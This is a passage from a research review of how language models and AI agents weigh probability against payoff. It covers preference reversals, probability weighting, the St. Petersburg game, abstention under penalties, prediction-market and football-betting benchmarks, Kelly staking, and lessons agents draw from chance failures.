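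The inconsistency rate is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices rank the two bets differently. If c is the share of choices that go to the P-bet, and v is the share of price comparisons that put the P-bet higher, with ties split evenly, the rate is c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v. Suppose a model chooses the P-bet 80% of the time, and prices the D-bet higher in 60% of comparisons, the P-bet higher in 30% and both the same in 10%. Splitting the ties makes v 35%. The model chooses the P-bet but prices the D-bet higher in 0.8 × 0.65 = 52% of combinations, and does the opposite in 0.2 × 0.35 = 7%, so its inconsistency rate is 59%.

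| Reasoning setting | Inconsistency rate | Chose the P-bet, priced the D-bet higher | Chose the D-bet, priced the P-bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 48.4% | 38.9% | 9.5% |
| Highest | 30.7% | 25.4% | 5.3% |

These are averages over the four models in the main format. Most of the inconsistency is in the same direction as in people. Every model was more consistent at its highest setting, with Claude improving the most and GPT-5.5 the least.

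### Noise, memory or a pull towards the prize

A rate of 48.4% is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that chose by coin toss would score 50%. However, the models chose the P-bet 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher (the second-to-last column of the table minus the last), or 20 points more often at the highest settings. If both answers were random, that difference would be close to zero. The models were also rarely inconsistent on the eight check pairs, so they could compare gambles when probability and payoff did not favour different gambles.

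The treatment of ties is a bigger problem. The researcher counted two prices as tied if they were within 25 cents of each other. Suppose a risk-neutral model prices two equally valuable bets the same and always chooses the P-bet, which loses no expected value. The formula still gives it an inconsistency rate of 50%, all of it in the human direction. This case is realistic, since Marks and Vollberg found that most models take the sure option when it is worth the same as the gamble. For ties to explain the whole 25.4% at the highest settings, about half of the pairs would have to end in tied prices. Only some of the pairs had nearly equal expected values, so there is probably a real reversal, but it may be much smaller than the table suggests.

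The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the original experiments, which have been in textbooks for decades. The bets used unusual amounts, with top prizes between $10.04 and $32.65, so a model could not repeat a published answer. It could still recognise the type of question when it saw both bets together. It seems less likely to have done so when it priced a single bet in a separate session, with nothing to suggest a preference reversal.

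Lichtenstein and Slovic favoured scale compatibility as the explanation for people's reversals. Because a price is in dollars, the dollar prize has too much influence on it. This also predicts the right direction for the models. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports similar human reversals for delayed payments, which involve no odds to misjudge, and attributes them to the difficulty of comparing unlike options. Either explanation would fit the improvement at higher reasoning settings, since a model that calculates needs neither an anchor nor a rough comparison. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, and the researcher doesn't claim that it does. Testing unfamiliar kinds of gamble and checking whether the D-bet prices exceed expected value would help.

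That check matters because a reversal does not show whether the choice or the price is wrong. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose each bet roughly half the time, and their errors came mostly from overpricing the D-bet. The posted averages for the lowest settings are compatible with models choosing the P-bet from 39% to about 90% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models rank gambles inconsistently, but weaker evidence that they prefer the likelier win.

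### What the likelier win can cost

The researcher illustrates the pattern with a small business that asks a model which of two sales leads to call first. Lead A has an 80% chance of a $300 job, and lead B has a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends A but puts a higher price on B. Lead A has an expected value of 0.8 × $300 = $240 and lead B has one of 0.2 × $1,400 = $280, although the researcher describes them as equal.

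With the correction, B is worth more than A, so the model prices the leads in the right order but chooses the wrong one, at least for a business that can tolerate some risk. If the leads were worth the same, either choice would be fine and the only fault would be the inconsistency between the model's prices and its choice. If the lead it doesn't call goes cold, choosing A gives up $40, a seventh of what B is worth.

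The business might take a long time to notice the lost income. Over 100 such decisions, always calling the likelier lead brings in $24,000 on average, and always calling the other brings in $28,000. But the second total varies so much that calling the likelier leads would still bring in more about a quarter of the time. It would also win about 80 jobs instead of 20, so a manager who counted successes would think the model was doing very well. A business that needs some income this month to stay open could have a good reason to call the likelier lead, but the model would need that information.

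### How models weigh small probabilities

A model might also misjudge the odds. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, measured this in models that are now old. They had each model choose between gambles and sure amounts to find its certainty equivalents, then fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo switched between the gamble and the sure amount consistently enough to analyse.

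Unlike people, neither model distorted the probabilities of gains. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities in the same direction as people, but more strongly. The human formula for losses raises a 1% chance to about 4%. If nothing else affected the decision, someone who weighed a 1% risk of losing $10,000 that way would pay up to about $400 for insurance worth $100 on average, and GPT-4 Turbo would pay even more. Overweighting rare losses would make a model less likely to accept a bet that usually wins a little and occasionally loses a lot. However, Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was less reliable with losses and sometimes acted against its own stated strategy, so the fitted curve may partly reflect erratic answers.

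Later estimates do not settle the question. When the odds were stated, Ge and colleagues estimated the weighting parameter γ at 0.80 to 0.89 for six of their seven frontier models and at 0.79 for people, which seems to show that models and people distort probabilities similarly. But the human estimate fell to 0.13 when they fitted a different version of prospect theory to the same choices, so it is weak evidence about the weighting of a 1% chance.

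Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put a classic question about probability weighting to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, 100 times each. All four gave some answers that matched neither a rational chooser nor the typical person. This was the only one of the study's sixteen questions to which all four gave such answers. So these older models were neither simply copying people here nor calculating reliably. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have estimated probability weighting separately for chances below 5%, where most lotteries and insured disasters lie.

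A model's choices may also fit no standard formula, as *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* suggests for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In that study, every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied. The model repeatedly chose between two gambles, and a random new gamble replaced the one it rejected. After 3,000 rounds, the gambles it had kept choosing showed which combinations of odds it preferred.

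Expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of risk, implies a fixed rate of exchange between chances. For a risk-neutral chooser, moving one percentage point from the $0 outcome to the $100 outcome is always worth the same as moving two points from $0 to $50. A cautious chooser would have a different rate, but would also apply it to every gamble. In prospect theory, the rate varies between gambles in a particular pattern. The researchers judged by eye that Gemma's map fitted neither theory, but they drew the prospect-theory map with only one set of parameters, and others might have fitted better. For Gemma too, the results changed when the researchers asked what it would pay for each gamble instead of asking it to choose between them.

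In later tests, the researchers used two choices. One resembled buying a lottery ticket, with a 5% chance of winning $100 against a sure $5. The other resembled buying insurance, with a 5% chance of losing $100 against a sure loss of $5. The researchers could make the model take more or fewer risks by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Because the model's preference changed so easily, it probably didn't result from a calculation.

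### A game with rare, enormous prizes

The best recent evidence on very small probabilities comes from the St. Petersburg game, a three-century-old puzzle in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, and it doubles with each additional toss. The chance of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Yet three games in four pay $4 or less, and people usually offer only a small sum to play.

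*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. Nearly all named a finite amount, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. These bids resemble human ones and are also sensible. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same, as Bernoulli assumed, a person with $1,000 should pay at most about $11, and a millionaire about $21.

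The researchers then tried three variations of the game. One stopped after 20 tosses and paid the top prize of about $1 million if they all came up tails. In another, the player had $10,000 and played 100 times for the same fee each time. A third told the model that it had either $100 or $10,000. The table shows how many models answered strictly according to the mathematics.

| Version of the game | Bid that follows the mathematics to its limit | Models out of 28 |
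|---|---|---|
| Original | No limit | 2–3 |
| Stops after 20 tosses | $21 | 25–26 |
| 100 games with $10,000 | $100 a game, which is all the money | 13–15 |
| Told how much money it has | The whole sum | 13 |

The $21 is the expected value of the shortened game. Each of the 20 tosses contributes $1, and the run of 20 tails contributes another $1. A player who pays $21 loses money in 15 games out of 16. More than half of the expected value, $11, comes from games that begin with ten tails, which happens about once in 1,000 games. A model that judged the game by how often a player comes out ahead would never bid $21. Almost all of these models therefore gave full weight to prizes with tiny probabilities, which is the opposite of what probability–payoff confusion predicts.

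The 28 models behind this result are better at calculation than models in general, because Huang and colleagues left out any that could not work out the game's expected value. They also grouped a few infinite or impossible bids with the exact answers. The models named prices instead of choosing between options. In the reversal experiment, models tended to rank the D-bet higher when they set prices than when they chose, so a fair test would also offer them a sure $15 in place of the shortened game.

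The two sets of bids are also inconsistent. The original game never pays less than the shortened one, and it pays more whenever the first 20 tosses are tails. Anyone who would pay $21 for the shortened game should therefore pay at least that much for the original, but many models offered less. They may have copied the $10 or $20 that texts describe as a reasonable offer in the famous puzzle, then calculated a bid for the less familiar version, which has a finite expected value. Telling the models to work out the expected value first did not eliminate the low bids for the original game, and 23 of the 28 still offered a finite amount.

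Maximising expected value can be unwise. A player who pays $100 a game for 100 games stakes the entire $10,000. A hundred games usually pay out less than $2,000 in total, and the player gets the $10,000 back fewer than 2 times in 100. About half of the models made this bid. Huang and colleagues call it "computationally rational", and it does maximise expected value, but only because of prizes that the player will almost certainly never win and that nobody could pay. These models gave the rare payoff too much weight.

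Most of these patterns persisted despite attempts to make the models respond more like humans. Adding "Imagine you are a human" raised the number of human-like responses to the altered games only from 13 to 27 out of 112, and 73 responses did not change category.

### Betting on an answer

Agents are rarely offered lotteries, but they constantly decide whether to act on an answer that could be wrong, which can also be a skewed gamble. Suppose a model is 95% sure of an answer that earns 1 point if right and loses 30 if wrong, while abstaining earns nothing. Answering is the same gamble as the earlier bet with the rare $30 loss, so the model should abstain. In general, if a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses λ points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is about 97% for a penalty of 30.

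In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow this rule. They gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 points, and asked how confident the models were. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference. A chooser who considered only the chance of being right would behave the same way, because the penalty doesn't change that chance.

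When the researchers applied the rule to the models' own stated confidence, the scores rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-5-mini's average at penalties of 10 or more went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Even with the rule applied, all ten models scored below zero, which is what they would have scored by abstaining on every question. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know how uncertain they are but fail to act on it. On this test, however, the models were also bad at judging their chances, with stated confidence that was off by 47 to 85 percentage points on average.

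*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) separates these skills more clearly, though mostly with models from 2024. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on difficult science questions under several scoring rules. Under one rule, a correct answer earned nothing and a mistake cost a point, so the models had nothing to gain by answering. They still refused only 6% to 42% of questions, depending on the model.

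The researchers then replaced the questions with four closed boxes, one of which held a prize, and kept the scoring rules the same. Under the rule with nothing to gain, refusals rose to between 93% and 99%. The researchers read 100 responses of each kind and found that the models had reasoned about expected value in 95 of the box responses but only 4 of the science responses. The models could evidently do the arithmetic but rarely used it when they also had a question to answer.

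At least one mistake came from neglecting the probability rather than the payoff. In one printed response, a model was 95% confident, with 1 point to gain and 8 to lose. Answering was worth (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 8) = 0.55 points on average, but the model focused on the size of the penalty and judged that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain.

Splitting the task into three calls helped a lot. The researchers asked for an answer in the first call and for the model's confidence in the second. In the third, they gave the model the answer, the confidence and the scoring rule, and asked it to decide whether to answer or refuse. With 1 point for a correct answer and −8 for a mistake, GPT-4o's average score on the science questions rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Asking for all three steps in a single prompt lowered its score slightly. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also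 did better with separate calls. The average over six models was still −1.31 with separate calls, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

### When a model abstains for the wrong reason

A model may abstain more often because of the prompt's wording rather than the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, under a rule that states a threshold. If the threshold is 75%, abstaining earns three quarters of the credit for a correct answer, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

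Moon also removed the need to judge confidence by showing the models one of their own answers, a stated probability that it was correct, and the threshold, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. This is much worse than the near-perfect refusals with the boxes, but those came from far larger models that could reason in writing before deciding, while Moon read the small models' decisions directly from the probabilities of two letters.

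Larger models do take some account of the threshold. According to Moon, a case study by Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that always abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers evidence that confidence also affects the decision. Models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then faced them again with an option to abstain, and the researchers used the models' confidence to predict when they would abstain. But the prompt warned models to avoid errors and did not state a penalty for them, so a model could respond to its doubts without weighing any payoffs.

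A model can estimate the odds accurately without basing its choice on them. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models pictures unrelated to the investment on offer, then had them choose between a safe and a risky asset. Pleasant pictures raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, but the models' estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values.

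## Whether agents turn good forecasts into good decisions

An agent that trades has to estimate how likely an event is, and then decide whether the price makes it worth betting on. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and its contract costs 95 cents. A buyer will be right nine times out of ten but will lose 5 cents per contract on average, since 0.90 × $1 − $0.95 = −$0.05. If another event has a 10% chance and its contract costs 5 cents, the buyer will gain 5 cents per contract on average, even though nine out of ten of these contracts will pay nothing. An agent that buys whatever it expects to happen will buy the first contract and ignore the second, even if both of its forecasts are right.

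Researchers have let many models bet on sport and trade on these markets, and most of the models lost money. Probability–payoff confusion could explain the losses, but so could poor forecasts, market prices that already reflected the models' information, or stakes that were too large.

### How much to stake

The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the share of one's money to stake for the fastest long-run growth:

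f* = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins. For the 5-cent contract, r is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so f* = (19 × 0.10 − 0.90)/19 = 1/19, or about 5.3%. Someone with $1,000 would stake $52.63 and end up with $2,000 if the event happened or $947.37 if it didn't. For the 95-cent contract, the formula gives a negative number, so they should not buy it.

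Kelly's rule treats each doubling of wealth as worth the same, as Bernoulli did, so a Kelly bettor is not risk-neutral. A risk-neutral bettor would put the whole $1,000 on the 5-cent contract and lose everything nine times out of ten.

The rule assumes that p is correct, and overconfidence can lead to severe losses. If the bettor thinks the 10% event has a 20% chance, the formula gives a stake of 15.8% of their money. Each bet still has a positive expected value, but over many bets their money shrinks by about 1.6% per bet, whereas the correct stake would make it grow by about 2.1%. An agent can therefore apply the formula correctly and still go broke because its forecasts are overconfident. Staking only a quarter of the formula's amount, with the same mistaken forecast, gives growth of about 2.0% per bet. Experienced gamblers often stake such a fraction ("fractional Kelly") because they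 don't fully trust their own estimates.

### When an accurate forecast makes money

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (July 2026) proved a general link between accuracy and profit in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* They measure accuracy with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Each such rule has a matching betting strategy. If a forecaster's expected score is better than the market price's, that strategy has a positive expected profit, provided the forecaster can buy without raising the price too much.

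The result is easiest to see with the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and what happens. Let p be the forecast, q the price and t the true probability of an event that either happens or doesn't. The matching bet is to buy 2(p − q) contracts, or to sell if the number is negative. Leaving aside the effect of the purchase on the price, the expected profit is:

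2(p − q)(t − q) = [(t − q)² − (t − p)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage in accuracy over the market. The last part measures how far the forecast is from the price and is never negative. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market therefore always has a positive expected profit.

A less accurate forecaster can also profit if the disagreement part of the formula is large enough. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a contract costs 50 cents and the event has a 60% chance. A forecaster who puts the chance at 90% is much further from the truth than the price is. But they buy 0.8 contracts, each worth 10 cents more than it costs, and so make 8 cents on average. In the formula, the accuracy part is −0.08 and the disagreement part is 0.16. Buying was a good decision because the forecaster was right that the contract was underpriced, even though they were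 wrong about the probability.

That forecaster would do very badly with the Kelly criterion. Believing they had a 90% chance of winning at even odds, they would stake 80% of their money each time, and over many bets their money would shrink by about a quarter per bet. The theorem concerns the expected profit from a single bet and doesn't guarantee that a forecaster who keeps betting will avoid ruin.

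For an event with two outcomes, the matching bet always means buying when the forecast is above the price and selling when it is below. Gu and colleagues also proved that no essentially different rule offers the same guarantee. With three or more outcomes, the relative sizes of the bets also matter, and a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still lose money by betting only on the outcome where their forecast differs most from the price.

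### A season of football betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do all of this themselves. Each agent played through the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time, aiming to grow its money as much as possible. It had decades of past results, player statistics and betting odds, and it could write and run its own prediction programs. After each matchday it received the new results. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, but could bet as little as a penny.

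Five models each played the season five times at their highest reasoning settings. All five lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs ended in profit.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Forecast error above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
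| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

The last column uses log loss, a measure that heavily penalises confidence in the wrong result. Every model's forecasts scored worse than the odds on the matches it bet on, and the models with the worst forecasts lost the most money. Grady and colleagues therefore think poor forecasting was the main cause of the losses and poor staking made them worse.

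The agents often chose their stakes very poorly. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion, but in 9 of the 25 runs the agent used no principled staking method, and in 7 it wrote code for the Kelly formula and never used it. One Kimi K2.5 run ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. Kimi had earlier written a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, which would never have allowed such a bet.

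Agents also failed to act on what they learned. In three critiques of its own strategy, one GLM-5 run correctly attributed its losses to assuming a fixed 25% chance of a draw and overrating home teams, but it didn't fix either problem. Another GLM-5 run refused to bet on Luton after noticing that the data contained none of its top-division matches, since it had not played at that level since 1992, but kept betting on the two other newly promoted teams. Runs that kept updating their approach lost 11.1% on average, while those that never did lost 70.0%. Adapting may not explain the whole difference, because the stronger models were also the ones that adapted. It is also unclear how many runs never retrained their prediction model, because Grady and colleagues write that most didn't, but their own count of failures gives 7 out of 25.

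In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent misjudged the chances of draws and of unlikely winners. Small errors in probability matter a great deal when payoffs are skewed. A £1 bet that pays back £10 if it wins loses 10% on average when the chance of winning is 9%, but an agent that puts the chance at 11% expects to gain 10%. That agent weighs the payoff properly but loses money on average because its forecast is off by two percentage points.

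The odds in KellyBench include a bookmaker's margin, so the probabilities they imply add up to about 105.3%. If the bookmaker spreads that margin evenly, a bettor who knows no more than the market loses an average of about 5% of the money staked. If that bettor placed 115 bets, GPT-5.4's average per season, and staked about 1.4% of the starting money on each, they would lose about as much as GPT-5.4 did. Forecasts no better than the odds would therefore be enough to explain GPT-5.4's average result.

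Even so, an agent with no advantage could have kept almost all its money by betting pennies, and one GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets after concluding that it couldn't beat the market. The other losing agents kept betting as though they had an advantage, often because a strategy they had tested on past seasons would have made money. They were overconfident in their forecasts, which is a different mistake from ignoring the payoff.

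People did somewhat better, although the comparison is based on little evidence. A person with two years' experience of modelling football, working for a week, made 5.1% from 39 bets. By that person's own estimates, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money over the season. A deep-learning researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%. Grady and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the criteria experts had used to judge the agents' strategies, such as whether they staked a fraction of the Kelly amount. It then lost an average of only 0.7% over three runs, so some of the earlier losses were probably avoidable with the same model and data.

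These scores date from April 2026 and may not apply to later models. By July, Gu and colleagues had collected thousands of market forecasts, including some from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models forecast slightly better than the market price. If they also did so for football, the main cause of the losses in KellyBench would no longer apply to them.

### Being right on prediction markets

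*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) seems to compare accuracy and profit more directly. It gave seven models the news, prices and waiting orders for about 5,100 Polymarket contracts in February 2026, and let them skip any contract. Accuracy in the table is the share of a model's chosen positions that turned out right.

| Model | Accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | +6.2% |
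| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | +17.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | −17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | −11.4% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | −9.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | −25.2% |

Accuracy is evidently a poor guide to returns here, as expected when some contracts cost 5 cents and others 95. Trinity was wrong more often than right but lost less than GPT-OSS, which was right 58% of the time. MiMo made almost three times Gemini's return with much lower accuracy.

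The two profits could easily be luck. MiMo's average return per trade was only 0.02 times the standard deviation of its returns. Even with 5,000 independent trades, the average would be just 1.4 standard errors above zero, and contracts on the same event are not independent. The returns also depended on a few wins of more than 1,000%, which are possible only on contracts that cost less than about 9 cents.

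PolyBench can't show whether the models would have chosen sensible bets, because its rules partly substitute probability for expected payoff. It discarded any purchase in which the model was less than 60% confident, so a model that correctly gave a 5-cent contract a 10% chance of paying out could not buy it. It also set the stake at $10 multiplied by the model's confidence, whatever the price. A model that was 90% sure of a 95-cent contract would have staked $9 on a bet that loses money on average, although the instructions asked for bets only where the model's estimate differed clearly from the market's.

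Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, found a similar problem in training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict whether the price of Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. They rewarded it for each correct answer, regardless of the size of the price movement. The trained model predicted much better than the untrained one but earned a lower total return in simulated trading. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, report a return of −14.8% for the model's most accurate version.

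Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which gave a correct prediction the same credit on a quiet day as on the day of a crash. A trader who gains 0.5% on each of nine days and loses 6% on the tenth is right 90% of the time and still loses about 1.7% overall. The model need not have confused probability with payoff, though. It was rewarded for accurate predictions and became more accurate, and a fixed rule turned those predictions into trades, so it never had to weigh a payoff.

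### The same forecasts under different rules

Gu and colleagues studied decisions more cleanly by keeping the forecasts fixed and changing only the betting rule. Using 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket, they compared bets based on the Brier score with several common rules. The table shows the simulated returns for four of the best forecasters, some with prompt version B. The returns in the last three columns are calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

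| Model | Brier-based bets | Kelly-style division of a fixed budget | Only the largest disagreement in each event | Full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +38.9% | +14.6% | +8.8% | −100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +29.0% | +12.2% | −19.3% | −100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +26.7% | +11.0% | −13.2% | +1,247% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | +16.8% | +8.2% | −3.5% | −100% |

Betting on Claude Fable 5's forecasts could thus earn 29%, lose 19% or lose everything, depending on the betting rule. Full Kelly staking ruined three of the four models and multiplied GPT-5.6's money by more than 13, but that gain was so uncertain that it is almost no help in predicting what would happen next time.

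GPT-5.5 is a real example of a model that profited without being more accurate than the market. Its accuracy relative to the market lowered its return by 15.4 percentage points, but its disagreement with the market raised it by 32.2. Accuracy still matters a great deal. In a further simulation, Gu and colleagues created forecasters that were all more accurate than the market by the same amount, or all less accurate by that amount. The more accurate forecasters made money under every version of the matching bets, and the less accurate ones always lost money.

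Most of the 18 models lost money in these simulations, which also assumed that the bets would not move the price. The researchers, one of whom works for Kalshi, also ran a small live test on that market, in which Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67 in 26 days. Only 50.9% of its bets won, so its win rate alone would have made it look no better than a coin toss. Leaving out the three best and three worst trades lowers the return from 80% to 24%, so much of the profit came from a few large wins.

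Wang and colleagues ran a much smaller replay, applying five trading rules to forecasts that their own trading agent had made on Polymarket. A forecast's edge is the estimated probability minus the price.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with stakes in proportion to the edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on every edge above five percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
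| $10 on trades that pass the agent's risk checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| Those 42 trades, with a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% |

The last two rows contain the same trades, so the stakes alone turned a small loss into a gain. The first two rows also share their trades, but larger stakes on larger edges made that loss five times as big. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent should first filter out bad trades and only then adjust the stakes. The advice is sensible, but with 42 trades, some not yet settled, a few outcomes could have decided the result. The researchers also built the agent that uses the winning rule, and they call the results preliminary.

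The forecasts in the replay were poor. Their average Brier score was 0.329, where lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. This probably explains why staking in proportion to the edge did so badly here, while bets that grow with disagreement did so well for Gu and colleagues' best forecasters. When a forecaster is worse than the market, its largest disagreements are often its largest mistakes. The two rules also differ because the number of contracts grows with the edge in the theorem, while in the replay the number of dollars does, which buys many more of the cheap contracts that seldom pay.

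### Bad beliefs or bad bets

These studies don't show whether a model with a good forecast would choose a bad betting rule, which is how confusion between probability and payoff would show up. When agents chose their own bets, as in KellyBench, they lost money, but their forecasts varied along with their decisions, so either could have caused the losses. When researchers held the forecasts fixed, a formula placed the bets instead of the model. Those studies show that good forecasts can lose money under a bad rule.

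Live trading has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, Prediction Arena, in which six leading models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days and lost between 16% and 31%. Because the models had full control of their trading, the losses could reflect any mix of causes, including buying likely events at too high a price, misjudging the events, and paying too much in fees.

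Agents may also form poor beliefs because they have to anticipate other people. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, asked models to predict the next position in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move at once. GPT-6 Sol predicted the whole board correctly 40.5% of the time when it was given every player's orders, but only 7.5% when it was given just one player's. Models also overestimated how often their plans would succeed, which would lead an agent to take bad gambles even if it multiplied probabilities by payoffs correctly.

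A better test would give an agent a fixed forecast and change only the price. With a forecast of 90%, the agent should buy at 85 cents and refuse at 95. With a forecast of 10%, it should buy at 5 cents and refuse at 15. An agent that buys the likely event at both prices and the unlikely one at neither is judging by probability alone. Asking the agent to choose a stake would also show whether it bets more when the odds are better or just when it is more confident of winning. The closed boxes in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* were a simple version of this test, and even models from 2024 nearly always declined them when they had nothing to gain. I therefore expect current models to pass when the forecast and the price are side by side. I am less sure they would still compare the two in the middle of a long task, because many KellyBench agents wrote the right formula and then failed to use it.

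### A lesson learned from bad luck

Outside markets, agents rarely see a price, but they still have to decide how much weight to give a single outcome. Many agents now write a short lesson after each task and read it before the next one. If a good decision fails by chance, the agent may write a lesson against making that decision again.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in October with 11 models and 256 invented office and computing tasks, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index. Each task offered two tools that cost the same. A log of the last 180 to 365 runs showed that one tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other only 50% to 70%. In the main test, the previous run had used the better tool, which had failed for no particular reason. The model wrote a lesson about that run, using the published instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system.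 A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the previous run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool.

If a tool has worked 211 times out of 240, one more failure lowers its success rate from 87.9% to 87.6%, which should hardly affect the choice of tool. Yet the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the written lesson, compared with 0.4% when they knew about the failure but read an irrelevant note instead. Without the lesson, the chance failure had almost no effect on these models, unlike the older ones that mostly avoided an option in the round after a loss.

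Switching tools was sometimes reasonable. A recent failure could mean that a tool has just broken, so some caution makes sense unless the agent has been told that failures are independent of one another. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log included that statement, and about 18 points in the half where it did not.

The effect also varied by model in Nakayashiki's exploratory breakdown. It was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the largest effect at about 35 points. It was small or absent in the three Claude 5.5 models and the two GPT-6 models. Each model wrote the lessons it later read, so the experiment doesn't show whether some models write worse lessons or follow them too readily.

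The instructions for writing lessons seem to be part of the problem. After a failure, ReasoningBank instructs the model to write "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which assumes that something needs to change. When Nakayashiki added a reminder to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, choices of the worse tool fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. They fell to 3.1% with a different set of instructions, which was the same after success and failure and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change.

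The models almost never made the opposite mistake of learning to trust the worse tool after it happened to work. The log showed that the tool was unreliable, and one success did not outweigh that evidence. An agent that keeps only its lessons and discards the log would lack this protection.

### Settling early on a partner

Some agents have no log to consult and must learn from their own choices. In the delegation experiment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, agents chose between two partners, one that answered correctly 60% of the time and one that did so 50% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-4 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B were among the models that settled on a partner too early.

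Early results are a very unreliable guide to a difference this small. If an agent tries each partner once and only one succeeds, the successful one is the worse partner 40% of the time. Even after each partner has done 25 tasks, the worse one will have the better record about 20% of the time. Choosing the worse partner also causes only about five extra failures in 50 tasks. The researchers compared the agents with a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to options it has tried less often. Unlike the agents, the algorithm kept testing both partners before mostly using the better one. In a more complex version of the task, telling the agents to balance testing and using their partners often worked worse than choosing partners at random.

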